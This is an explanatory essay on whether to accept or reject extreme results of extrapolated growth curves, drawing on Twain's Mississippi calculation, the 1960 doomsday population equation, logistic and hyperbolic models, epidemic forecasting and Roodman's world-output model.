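# When an extrapolated growth curve implies an extreme outcome: accept the outcome or reject the method?

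## What an extreme extrapolation is and the ways to answer it

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past values of a quantity and extending it to predict future values. Demographers, economists and engineers all use it, and it often works over short periods. Over longer periods, the curve may lead to an extreme outcome, a result that is far outside anything observed or seems absurd, such as an infinite population or an economy that doubles every year. One can then accept the outcome, treat it as proof that the method has failed, or choose among several positions in between.

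Mark Twain joked in *Life on the Mississippi* (1883) that science yields "wholesale returns of conjecture out of such a trifling investment of fact," and used the river as his example. The Mississippi shortens itself when it breaks through the narrow neck of a bend and abandons the loop. By Twain's count, the stretch between Cairo, Illinois, and New Orleans had shrunk from 1,215 miles to 973 in 176 years, or a little over a mile and a third per year. He calculated that at this rate the stretch must have been more than 1,300,000 miles long a million years ago and would be a mile and three-quarters long in 742 years.

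Redoing Twain's division gives a loss of 1.375 miles per year, or 242 miles in 176 years. At that rate, the river's length reaches zero after about 708 years and is minus 47 miles at Twain's date, 742 years on. The arithmetic is the same below zero, although the line no longer describes a river.

### Two valid arguments from one premise

Twain's argument rests on a conditional: if the river shortens by the same amount every year, then it was once more than a million miles long. Anyone who accepts the if-clause has to accept the then-clause. Logicians call this pattern *modus ponens*: if P then Q; P; therefore Q. Anyone who is sure that the river was never that long can instead reject the if-clause, using *modus tollens*: if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P. *If–Then Arguments*, a textbook chapter on deductive logic, explains that both patterns are valid. The two people accept the same conditional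 and both reason correctly, but they disagree about which is more credible, the model or the denial of its result. Validity cannot settle that disagreement, because it means only that true premises guarantee a true conclusion.

When a premise has a strange consequence, mathematicians sometimes reject the premise and sometimes accept the consequence. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay on the saying that one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens, takes an example of each from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If every polynomial equation with integer coefficients had a rational solution, then x² = 2 would have one, which would imply that some whole number is both even and odd. Mathematicians reject that premise. If every polynomial equation has a solution of some kind, then x² = −1 has one, and it is a number that is neither positive, negative nor zero. Mathematicians accepted that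 number and named it *i*. The two arguments are so similar in form that a reader could not tell from the form alone which conclusion to reject.

The backward step is also called the Moorean shift, after the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. When an idealist argued from abstract premises that time is unreal, Moore replied that this would mean he had not eaten breakfast before lunch that day. He was surer that he had eaten breakfast first than he was of any of the premises, so he concluded that at least one premise was false, without needing to know which. The philosopher William Lycan, in *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, defends the move against the charge that it begs the question. He argues that a deductive proof is only "an invitation to compare plausibility" between the premises and the denial of the conclusion. He adds that Moore never thought common sense was beyond correction. Astronomers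 used evidence to overturn the common-sense belief that the earth is flat and motionless, but an abstract metaphysical premise has no such evidence behind it.

The shift works perfectly against Twain's river, since the earth is only about 25,000 miles around, and against an infinite population. It is much weaker against a result that is merely unprecedented. Moore could rely on his memory of breakfast, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the world economy of 2060. People who find annual doubling absurd are usually extrapolating too, from the experience that economies grow by a few per cent a year. The premises on the other side are also of mixed quality. Past data are the kind of evidence that Lycan lets overrule common sense, but there may be very little support for the assumption that one equation will hold for decades beyond them. *One Man’s Modus Ponens* warns that the shift can become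 "a license for fanaticism", and a forecaster who rejects every startling result for being startling can never learn that one is true.

### Where the fault may lie, if there is one

The model in such an argument consists of several claims: that the past figures are right, that the equation describes them, and that the equation will keep holding until the date in question. *If–Then Arguments* calls the unstated claims in such a set secondary assumptions. For example, the claim that pushing the ignition button starts the car assumes that there is fuel in the tank and that the battery is not dead. Modus tollens applied to a set of claims proves that at least one is false but not which one, a point philosophers of science call the Duhem–Quine thesis. Lycan concedes that Moore's rebuttal likewise does not show where the sceptic went wrong, and he welcomes the further work of deciding which premise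 to give up and why. With growth curves, most of the work is deciding which claim to give up, because a forecaster who knows only that something is wrong does not know what to expect instead.

The data may be bad. Twain's 176 years probably run from 1699, the year of the oldest cut-off he could date, to 1875, when *The Atlantic Monthly* published his *Old Times on the Mississippi*. But 77 of his 242 miles come from cut-offs made, in his words, "at some forgotten time in the past". If all of them happened before 1699, the river lost only 165 miles in the period, or 0.94 miles per year, and would vanish after 1,038 years instead of 708. Better data change the date, but the result is still absurd, which is a good sign that the data aren't the main problem.

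In Twain's case the fault is in the equation. A straight line has no lowest value, but a river cannot be shorter than the direct distance between its ends, and it can only lose bends that it has. An equation can be wrong even when it fits the past well and its result sounds moderate. *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?*, by Adam Kucharski (Nautilus, 2015), describes one such case. In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst devised a curve that rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling. Fitted to the population of Belgium, it gave a ceiling of 6.6 million. Two years later he tried a different equation, which matched the same history but put the ceiling at 9.4 million. By 2015 Belgium had about 11 million people. In the 1920s the American biologist Raymond Pearl had good reason to dismiss a density of 4,000 people per square mile across the United States as "manifestly ridiculous", but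 his own model failed too. He and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a levelling curve to the census figures from 1790 to 1910. It matched them remarkably well and gave a limit of about 200 million, which the country passed in 1968.

The equation may also be right only over a limited range. The website *If Anyone Builds It*, which argues that superhuman AI would be extremely dangerous, takes roughly this position in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*. A line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two, and people have made successful predictions this way. What reaching a given height on the line would mean in the world is a separate question, and often the one that matters. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) apply the same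 idea to curves they fitted to world population and economic output, which become infinite around 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted the infinity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, not as a forecast of infinitely many people. They thought this change might have begun, since the growth rate of world population had already peaked at 2.1% around 1970.

The remaining possibility is that the result is true. In the 1930s Einstein described a thought experiment meant to expose an absurdity in quantum mechanics, which he called "spooky action at a distance". Decades later physicists ran the experiments and found the effect. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the case for taking extreme growth forecasts seriously in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He grants that every exponential trend ends, but argues that it need not end just when somebody happens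 to be analysing it. He thinks those who expect a trend in AI capability to fall short of some level should offer a model of what will stop it, or explain why they assume by default that it will stop early. That seems right, but those who expect the trend to continue must also justify their forecast, and the further ahead it reaches, the more they have to assume.

People who find the fault in a model very often conclude that the predicted result will not happen, which does not follow. *If–Then Arguments* lists this mistake as the fallacy of denying the antecedent: if P then Q; not P; therefore not Q. The Mississippi may well be shorter a century from now, because engineers may straighten it, but Twain's line is no evidence either way. Gary Drescher, in a passage from *Good and Real* quoted in *One Man’s Modus Ponens*, distinguishes invalidating an argument from countering it. Invalidating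 an argument means finding the broken step, which removes that argument as a reason to believe its conclusion. To counter it, someone has to give a reason for the opposite conclusion. Exposing a bad fit invalidates a forecast of explosive growth that rests on it, and the probability of explosive growth then returns to whatever the other evidence supports, which need not be low.

A related mistake is to treat a reason for rejecting an infinite outcome as a reason for rejecting very large finite ones. The population of the earth will certainly never be infinite, but that is not evidence against a population of twenty billion, or any other finite number the planet could hold. A curve that wrongly predicts an infinite value may still be a good guide up to some very large value.

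### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Much of the argument over extreme results depends on which of three curves the forecaster has fitted. Here N is the size of the quantity, t is time, and dN/dt is how much N grows per unit of time.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time:

dN/dt = rN

In exponential growth, the growth rate r is constant, so the doubling time is also constant, at 0.693/r. A quantity growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

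In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with the size of the quantity:

dN/dt = aN^(1+b), with b > 0

Dividing both sides by N shows that the percentage rate is aN^b, so a bigger N grows faster in proportion as well as in absolute amount. The solution is

N = [ab(T − t)]^(−1/b)

As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. The date T is the finite-time singularity, and it comes 1/(b × the initial growth rate) after the start. With b = 1 and initial growth of 2% a year, that is 50 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before (25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on), so infinitely many doublings fit into those 50 years. Making b smaller only delays the singularity. Johansen and Sornette point out that any positive power produces one. With b = 0.1 and the same initial growth, it is 500 years away. It disappears only at b = 0, where the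 equation becomes exponential again.

Hyperbolic growth is one kind of superexponential growth, which is any growth whose percentage rate rises over time. The historical record contains long stretches of it. By Johansen and Sornette's dates, world population took 123 years to grow from one billion to two (1804 to 1927) and 47 years to grow from two to four. World economic output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), whereas the earliest doublings must have taken millennia. Extrapolating such growth produced the best-known extreme result, the 1960 forecast of an infinite world population in November 2026. Roodman, who fitted such a curve to twelve thousand years of economic output, asks what to make of the fact that "good models of the past project an impossible future".

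Verhulst's logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling, K:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

While N is small beside K, the bracket is close to one and the growth rate is close to r. The rate falls to half of r when N reaches half the ceiling, and to zero when N reaches the ceiling. This assumes that K is fixed. Johansen and Sornette start from a version of the equation in which the growth rate is proportional to the unused room, K − N, and then let the ceiling rise with population, as people invent better farming and medicine. If K rises more than proportionally with N, N soon becomes negligible beside K and the equation reduces to the hyperbolic one, so the curve goes to infinity instead of leveling off.

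All three curves in the table start at 100 with a growth rate of 2% a year. The hyperbolic curve has b = 1 and the logistic one has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 125 | 122 |
| 20 | 149 | 167 | 148 |
| 40 | 223 | 500 | 213 |
| 49 | 266 | 5,000 | 248 |
| 50 | 272 | infinite | 252 |
| 100 | 739 | no value | 506 |
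| 200 | 5,460 | no value | 904 |

After ten years the three curves differ by less than 3%, well within the error of many historical series, and after twenty the exponential and logistic curves are still within 1% of each other. An analyst with two decades of slightly noisy data could not choose between those two on fit alone. By year 200 the exponential is six times the logistic. The hyperbolic curve pulls away sooner, but most of its rise comes in the last few years before the singularity, and beyond that date the formula gives negative numbers, as Twain's line does after 708 years.

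A curve's fit to past data cannot settle whether to accept an extreme extrapolation. We have to ask which assumption produces the extreme result, whether the cause of the past growth still operates, where growth must stop and how far away that limit is, and how accurate similar forecasts have been. We also have to ask how to weigh the model against the implausibility of its result, and which new observations would distinguish continued growth from a slowdown. All of these questions apply to curves of AI capability, where the dispute is currently most active.

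## Finding which assumption produces the extreme result

The first step is to state exactly what the extrapolation implies, including the quantity, date and value. A claim that population will explode is too vague to check until it becomes something like 27 billion people alive in 2020. The next step is to find out whether the extreme result comes from the data or the equation by changing one at a time. The first test keeps the equation and varies the data within their likely errors. Doing this to Twain's figures above made the river last 330 years longer, but the result was just as absurd. The second test keeps the data and fits a different equation. If the extreme result survives the first test but disappears in the second, it comes from the equation, and the dispute should be about why anyone chose that equation.

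In a short 2004 paper in *Nature*, Tatem and colleagues fitted one straight line to the men's winning times in the Olympic 100 metres and another to the women's. The women's line was steeper, and the two crossed in 2156, when the women's champion would run faster than the men's for the first time. Calling Bullshit's *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, a case study on misleading statistics, collects the replies. Kenneth Rice wrote to the journal that, by the same analysis, runners would finish in less than zero seconds by about 2636. A high school biology class in College Station, Texas, objected that the forecast extended 104 years of results over several centuries without accounting for what makes runners faster. The lines also fail when extended back to the first Olympic Games in 776 BC, where they give an implausibly slow winning time of 40 seconds.

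Rice's reply proves that the straight lines must fail before 2636, but not that they fail before 2156, so it leaves the original forecast unsupported without refuting it. The results of the next three Games are more informative. They all fell within the lines' margins of error, so the method worked as a forecast over about a decade. But the three women's times were all slower than the line, and refitting it with them moved the crossing more than eighty years later. When two lines have nearly the same slope, a small change in either slope moves their crossing a long way. The date of 2156 therefore depends on the data, but the forecast has a crossing at all because it uses straight lines with different slopes. Curves that level off at different finishing times for men and women need never cross. Tatem and colleagues did compare the straight line with other curves, and their statistical tests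 gave no reason to reject it.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

With growth curves the choice of equation matters even more, and a little algebra shows how long an exponential and a logistic curve stay close. The solution of the logistic equation is

N = K / (1 + Ae^(−rt))

where A is a constant set by the starting point. Far below the ceiling K, the second term in the bracket is much larger than one, and the curve is practically the exponential (K/A)e^(rt). Dividing that exponential by the logistic gives a simple rule. If the logistic has reached a share f of its ceiling, the exponential stands at 1/(1 − f) times the true value.

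| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential too high by | Growth rate, compared with the start | Doubling times since the 10% mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 99% | −3.5 |
| 10% | 11% | 90% | 0 |
| 25% | 33% | 75% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 900% | 10% | 6.3 |

(The last column counts in doubling times at the initial growth rate.)

Suppose a forecaster's data stop when the quantity is at 10% of its ceiling. Up to that point the two curves have never differed by more than 11%, and an exponential fitted to the data will come closer still, because the fitting procedure can lower its growth rate slightly to reduce the gap. Little more than three doubling times later, the exponential forecast is double the actual value. The only trace of the ceiling in the early data is a small fall in the growth rate, say from 2% a year to 1.8%, which ordinary measurement error can hide.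 This is why Verhulst could fit Belgium's history with two very different ceilings. A forecaster who draws an S-shaped curve through early data therefore has no better evidence for the ceiling than a rival who assumes there is none.

Epidemics are a good place to study the problem, since the data arrive daily and the outcome is known within months. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone can forecast the peak of an epidemic while it is still growing, and their abstract opens with the answer: "No, they can't." Their model sorts people into susceptible, confined, infected, and recovered or dead. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. If each case infects R₀ others at the start, a lockdown brings the epidemic under control only when

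R₀ × p/(p + q) < 1

When a lockdown begins, the curve of active cases bends downwards whether or not the lockdown meets this condition. If it does, cases peak and then fall; otherwise, they settle into slower exponential growth until susceptible people start to run out. A visible slowdown therefore does not prove that growth is about to end.

Castro and his colleagues fitted the model to Spain's figures for 1 to 29 March 2020. It matched them well and gave a 26% chance that cases would peak under the measures then in force. The likely paths ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Cases peaked around 18 April, but the forecast was not exactly wrong, because the measures had changed. On 30 March the government closed all non-essential businesses, which Castro and his colleagues think may have helped to bring about the peak. The model could not have accounted for this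 decision because it was fitted to earlier figures.

Better data would not have solved the problem. To show this, the researchers used the model itself to generate complete, error-free case numbers, with parameters for which the lockdown fails: cases double every 1.7 days at first and every 31 days long after the lockdown begins. When they fitted the model to the growing phase of these data, the forecasts still covered widely different paths and included a 3% chance that the lockdown would succeed. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. Even after Spain's real peak, the observed figures drifted away from the most likely forecast in about two weeks, and the date at which active cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

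In other outbreaks, the curve became informative only shortly after a turning point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fits a relative of the logistic curve to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto. The method could detect each turning point only five to ten days after it had happened. The second wave turned on 24 May. Fitted to data up to 25 May, the curve levelled off at 223 cases, with an error range of 200 to 247. With data up to 6 June, it levelled off at 249, just outside that range. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, the estimate of the epidemic's final size likewise settled only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. The paper suggests using knowledge from outside the curve to get around this. Mosquitoes spread Zika, and in Brazil they become scarce from May each year, so the turning point probably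 had to come before May. A logistic curve turns at half its ceiling, and by then the exponential is already too high by a factor of two. A forecaster who needs the answer sooner has to use knowledge of the mechanism, such as the mosquito season, and the same applies to choosing between rival fits to AI data.

### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) forecast in its title and subtitle that human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". That date has passed, so anyone can now check the whole forecast.

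They began with the ordinary growth equation dN/dt = aN, where a is the birth rate minus the death rate. In the logistic equation, a falls as the population grows, because animals in a crowded space compete for food. The authors accepted that this works for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. They thought people might be different. People communicate and can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be better at feeding and protecting its members, and a would rise with N:

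a = a₀N^(1/k)

This is the hyperbolic equation given earlier, with b equal to 1/k. Superexponential models of world output use a similar assumption about people and inventions.

To test the hypothesis, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and threw out any that seemed to be copies of one another. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

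with k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and a margin of 5.5 years either way on the date. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Under this formula the next doubling always takes about half of the time left before the singularity, which meant 34 years in 1960. (The paper prints the fraction as 0.445, but its own equation gives 0.503.) The choice of day was a joke. The decimal .87 does fall in the middle of November, but a margin of 5.5 years cannot pick out a Friday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

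Changing the data or the exponent moves the date of the singularity, but the curve still reaches infinity. The original ancient population figures were poor. The formula gives 95 million people at the time of Christ, whereas the curve Yakovenko (2025) fitted to modern estimates in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* gives about 190 million. Yet when he fitted the hyperbolic equation to current data for 1700 to 2000, the singularity moved only from 2026 to 2030. Changing the exponent has a larger effect. In the interactive version of the equation in the blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, a singularity around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits the history reasonably well. The margin of 5.5 years was therefore much too narrow, because it measured only the uncertainty in the date for a given form of the equation.

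Replacing the equation with an exponential removes the infinity. If the population starts at 3 billion in 1960 and grows at 2% a year, roughly the pace of that decade, it reaches about 10 billion in 2020. The extreme result therefore comes from one assumption, that the growth rate keeps rising as the population grows.

The authors also underestimated how far they were extrapolating. They wrote that they had to go only 4% beyond their last observation, which is true measured in calendar years since the birth of Christ. But the formula's population grows by a factor of 28 between that date and 1958, which is fewer than five doublings, and it would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

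### Thirty good years

The table sets the formula's population beside the recorded one, in billions. The recorded figures are United Nations estimates, rounded.

| Year | Formula | Recorded | Error of the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 11% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times the true figure |

The doomsday formula slightly underestimated world population for three decades. Many demographers had expected it to fail sooner. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in *Science* that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The remark appears in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reprints part of the journal's anniversary report. Umpleby's *Papers on World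 Population* lists the follow-ups, including James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). The mathematician Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), puts the start of the failure around 1993. With the published parameters, the formula overtakes the real population between 1994 and 1995.

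The forecast's failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate than in the totals. David Roodman, in his study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, dates the real rate's peak to 1968 and notes that it has since fallen by half. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it was 1.5% in 1960, 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. From 1960 to 1990 the real population grew by an average of 1.9% a year and the formula's by 2.0%, which is why the totals agree so well. But for most of that period the real rate was falling while the formula's was rising. The two rates had crossed by the late 1970s, about fifteen years before the totals did. Anyone checking only the totals would have thought the forecast was still accurate long after the process behind it had changed.

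Yakovenko recommends plotting the inverse of the population, 1/N, as physicists do for quantities that seem to be heading for infinity. Under hyperbolic growth with k = 1, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. It is much easier to see a departure from a straight line than from a steep curve. On his plot, the points from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to the line, and those after 2000 bend away above it.

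The same plot shows that the hyperbola heading for 2030 fits only from about 1700, not for the full two thousand years. Before that, population followed a much slower curve. Around 1700 the speed of growth quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Extending the older curve to the present gives about 0.8 billion people, a tenth of the real number. So population has twice left a curve that fitted its past, first rising above the older curve and later falling below the newer one.

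Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, and his new curve should be questioned in the same way as the old one. He modifies the equation so that 1/N turns back before it reaches zero. The modified formula puts the turn at exactly the date when the old one became infinite, so the timing comes from the equation. The United Nations' 2024 projections had the population growing until the 2080s. DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), also using United Nations figures, gives the current population as about 8.3 billion. That is already above Yakovenko's peak, although the United Nations figures run slightly higher than the World Bank series he used.

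### What ended the pattern

The quantity a in the equation is the birth rate minus the death rate. For most of the past both rates were high and growth was slow. Then better food, sanitation and medicine lowered the death rate, first in Europe and later elsewhere, while families went on having many children, so growth sped up. After some decades the birth rate fell too, and growth began to slow. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition. It produces a long period of accelerating growth, but only once, because death rates that have already fallen cannot keep falling at the same pace.

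A curve fitted while growth is accelerating contains no information about how the gap closes. The historian Bret Devereaux makes the same criticism of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population would always press against the food supply. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), he points out that Malthus extrapolated from an unusual period, the start of rapid growth in the transition's second stage. Von Foerster and his students rightly rejected Malthus's conclusion about famine, but they extrapolated from a later part of the same period.

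Birth rates fell for several reasons, and demographers still argue over their relative importance. Parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer of them. Children cost more to raise in cities than on farms and bring in less money. Women with schooling and paid work have usually wanted smaller families, and modern contraception let them have the number of children they wanted. Some governments also used force, notably in China's one-child policy and India's sterilisation campaigns, but fertility fell in many countries without such policies. Gibbs quotes Cohen as saying that von Foerster, in the 1960 model, "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

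Women had about five children each in the early 1960s. According to Mapping Ignorance, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports that, according to one analysis, humanity is probably already below replacement, the level at which each generation just replaces the one before. Population is still rising because the high birth rates of earlier decades left many people of childbearing age, and because people live longer.

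The 1960 paper describes this outcome surprisingly well. By its calculations, stopping growth would require cutting the birth rate to about half, or "just a little above two children" per family. It presents this as extraordinarily difficult and mentions laws and heavy taxes on large families among the proposals for achieving it.

### Whether the authors believed it

That passage matters to a dispute that the anniversary revived. In October 2026 *Science* published the economist Javier Birchenall's reflection on the paper. He treats the equation as a failed forecast and calls its failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances", as quoted on Slashdot. The acceleration after 1700 and the history of the transition both support his view.

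In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Luis Rocha (2026) replied that Birchenall had overlooked the joke. According to Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him, von Foerster never expected a singularity in 2026. He wanted to show that a fixed equation is hopeless for a system that can adapt and regulate itself, because some social, biological or ecological control would take effect first. He also wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. Birchenall reads the paper as modus ponens. Rocha reads it as modus tollens, in which von Foerster and his coauthors asserted the conditional and used the infinite population to make readers reject the if-clause.

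Good evidence supports Rocha's reading. The subtitle makes the infinite population conditional on an "if", and the paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster "does not really believe" in the infinity. Other evidence is less clear. The paper states that doomsday can be predicted to within about ten years, and nothing in that passage signals a joke. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that he never broke character, wrote spirited replies to his critics, and then never published on human population again. He had to rewrite one withering reply at the last moment because the letter it answered turned out to be a joke.

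The text also differs from Rocha's version on one important point. It argues that people could and should build a control, and that doing so would get harder every year as the gap between births and deaths widened. Rocha is right that the text treats the singularity as something to prevent, but it makes a rather pessimistic plea for intervention rather than predicting that the system would regulate itself.

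Birchenall is judging the equation and Rocha is judging its authors' intentions, so both can be right. The equation failed whatever they meant by it. The paper does better on Rocha's reading, since something did intervene. But the argument that something must intervene before infinity includes no date, cause or population size, so it was almost useless to anyone planning schools or farms in 1960. It would have been equally correct if growth had continued to 20 billion and then stopped in a famine.

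### What a reader could have known in 1960

The demographers' best-known objection was biological. The population's doubling time could become much shorter, but not shorter than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. This objection is sound, but it rules out the infinite population and little else. The formula's doubling time doesn't drop below nine months until the spring of 2025, when it gives a population of about 120 billion, so everything it implied before then passes the test.

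Common sense about crowding would not have been a much better test. The formula gives 26.6 billion people for 2020, or about 500 per square mile of land, and Japan was already more crowded than that in 1960. The forecast was badly wrong but not visibly absurd, so a reader who trusted the curve until it gave an absurd result would have trusted it for far too long.

The paper's own numbers allow a better test. If halving the birth rate would stop growth, there were about two births for every death. The formula's growth rate for 1960 was 1.5% a year, which implies about 3 births and 1.5 deaths per 100 people. At that birth rate, the population could not grow by more than 3% a year even if nobody died. The formula's growth rate passes 3% around 1994. After that, matching the formula would have required a higher birth rate than in 1960, even with no deaths. A reader could have concluded that the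 formula would probably fail by the mid-1990s. It did fail then, though the close match is partly luck, because the birth rate fell in the meantime.

The reader could also have known that birth rates were likely to fall. France's had been falling since around 1800, much of Europe had followed, and demographers had been describing the transition for decades. Some people recognized the possibility without studying demography. In November 1960 a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, read about the paper in *Time* and wrote von Foerster a long letter, which MacEachern found in his files. She was middle-aged and pregnant again against her wishes. If women could have only the children they wanted, she told him, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". He replied that he agreed with everything she said, though the equation had no term for the effect she described.

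Nobody in 1960 could have told from the population figures when growth would slow. The growth rate was still rising and would not peak for another eight years, so the reader was in the same position as Castro and his co-authors with the Spanish data of March 2020. The obvious alternative, the logistic curve, also had a bad record. Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel recall that researchers in the early twentieth century had tested it on whole human populations and found it inadequate, and the population of the United States was about to exceed Pearl's predicted limit. A careful reader would have used the formula for the next ten or twenty years, distrusted it from the 1990s on, and made no numerical forecast for 2026. That reader would have found reason to distrust it by considering births and deaths separately and asking how much each could still change.

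## Checking whether the cause of past growth still operates

Before extending a growth curve, a forecaster has to ask what caused the past growth and whether that cause will still operate over the forecast period. The forecaster can't determine either from how well the curve fits past data.

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented colour word. Call an object *grue* if someone observes it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before that date and it is blue. Suppose the date is the end of this century. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations imply different colours for the emeralds that miners will dig up in 2101. Anyone can build a rival generalisation like this for any set of data and make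 it continue in any direction.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on the words a speaker starts with. Let *bleen* mean blue if observed before the date, and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if observed before the date, and otherwise bleen", so for that speaker the definition of green mentions a date. Goodman thought a word becomes suitable for predictions through its record of use in earlier ones, which neither logic nor the data can supply.

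Growth curves raise the same problem in a less contrived form. On a graph whose vertical axis rises in equal multiples, exponential growth is a straight line and hyperbolic growth bends upwards. If the analyst also stretches the horizontal axis, so that 1,000, 100 and 10 years before the singularity are equally far apart, the hyperbola becomes straight and the exponential bends. Roodman plots world output on these axes, and the points follow the line remarkably well. But the straightness depends on the axes, and drawing the horizontal one requires a date for the singularity.

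The philosopher John Norton concludes from problems like Goodman's that facts about the particular subject, rather than a universal rule, determine which patterns it is reasonable to extend. He introduced this view, the material theory of induction, in 2003. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, it is reasonable to conclude that all bismuth does, but a few samples of wax melting at 91°C don't justify the same conclusion about all wax. The two inferences have the same form, but bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share a melting point, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures. A strong enough fact can make up for having very little data. Marie Curie could describe the crystals of radium chloride from a few specks because chemists already knew that a crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form.

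Peden (2021) writes in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* that most critics of Norton's material theory of induction have asked how it deals with David Hume's problem, that past experience supports a prediction only if one already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Samir Okasha is one of these critics. People learned by induction that elements have fixed melting points, so that fact seems to need another fact to support it, and so on without end. In *A Tale of Two Nortons*, Skeels explains Norton's reply that the chain ends in facts, which, unlike beliefs, do not need justifying. This reply helps a forecaster less than it seems to, because a forecaster has to work with beliefs about the facts.

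Thomas Kelly objects that people seem to make reasonable inductions even when they know no relevant local facts. Richard Dawid built such a case from Norton's own "dome", an imaginary set-up in which a ball resting on top of a dome may start to roll at any moment without a cause. Dawid thinks that "raw induction", from the pattern alone, has a limited role in such cases, and Peden defends Norton against him. This dispute makes little difference to forecasts of economic growth, because raw induction, if it is ever reasonable, applies only when people know nothing about the process. Economists know a fair amount about growth, including that one of its causes has changed.

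### Twelve thousand years of world output

Gross world product is the total value of the goods and services that the world produces in a year. Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. In his technical paper, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits these figures with an equation that is, in simplified form:

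growth rate = sY^B + δ + a random shock

Y is gross world product, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ is a constant that covers wear and tear. B corresponds to b in the earlier hyperbolic equation. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the first term, which accounts for nearly all of modern growth, doubles each time output grows about 3.5-fold.

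The shocks are the main difference from von Foerster's equation. A plague, for example, leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly, so one bad century can delay all later growth. Roodman adapted the mathematics from models of financial markets. He treats real history as one of many paths the same equation could have produced, and simulates thousands of others. In a sample of twenty simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE, the economy becomes infinite by 3000 BCE in one and is still finite in 5000 CE in others.

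Starting from 2019, Roodman's fitted model gives a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never explodes, even though he added randomness in the hope of making the infinity possible but not inevitable. The median explosion date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Like von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years, that range assumes the equation is right.

Varying the data within their likely errors barely moves the date. When Roodman cut the oldest figures by almost two-thirds, and the more reliable recent ones by less, the median moved to 2050. When he raised the figures by corresponding factors, it moved to 2043. Adding estimates back to a million BCE gave 2060 with annual figures after 1950, and 2041 with one figure per decade. Applying the equation to population instead of output moved the median much further, to 2175, presumably because population growth has already slowed so much.

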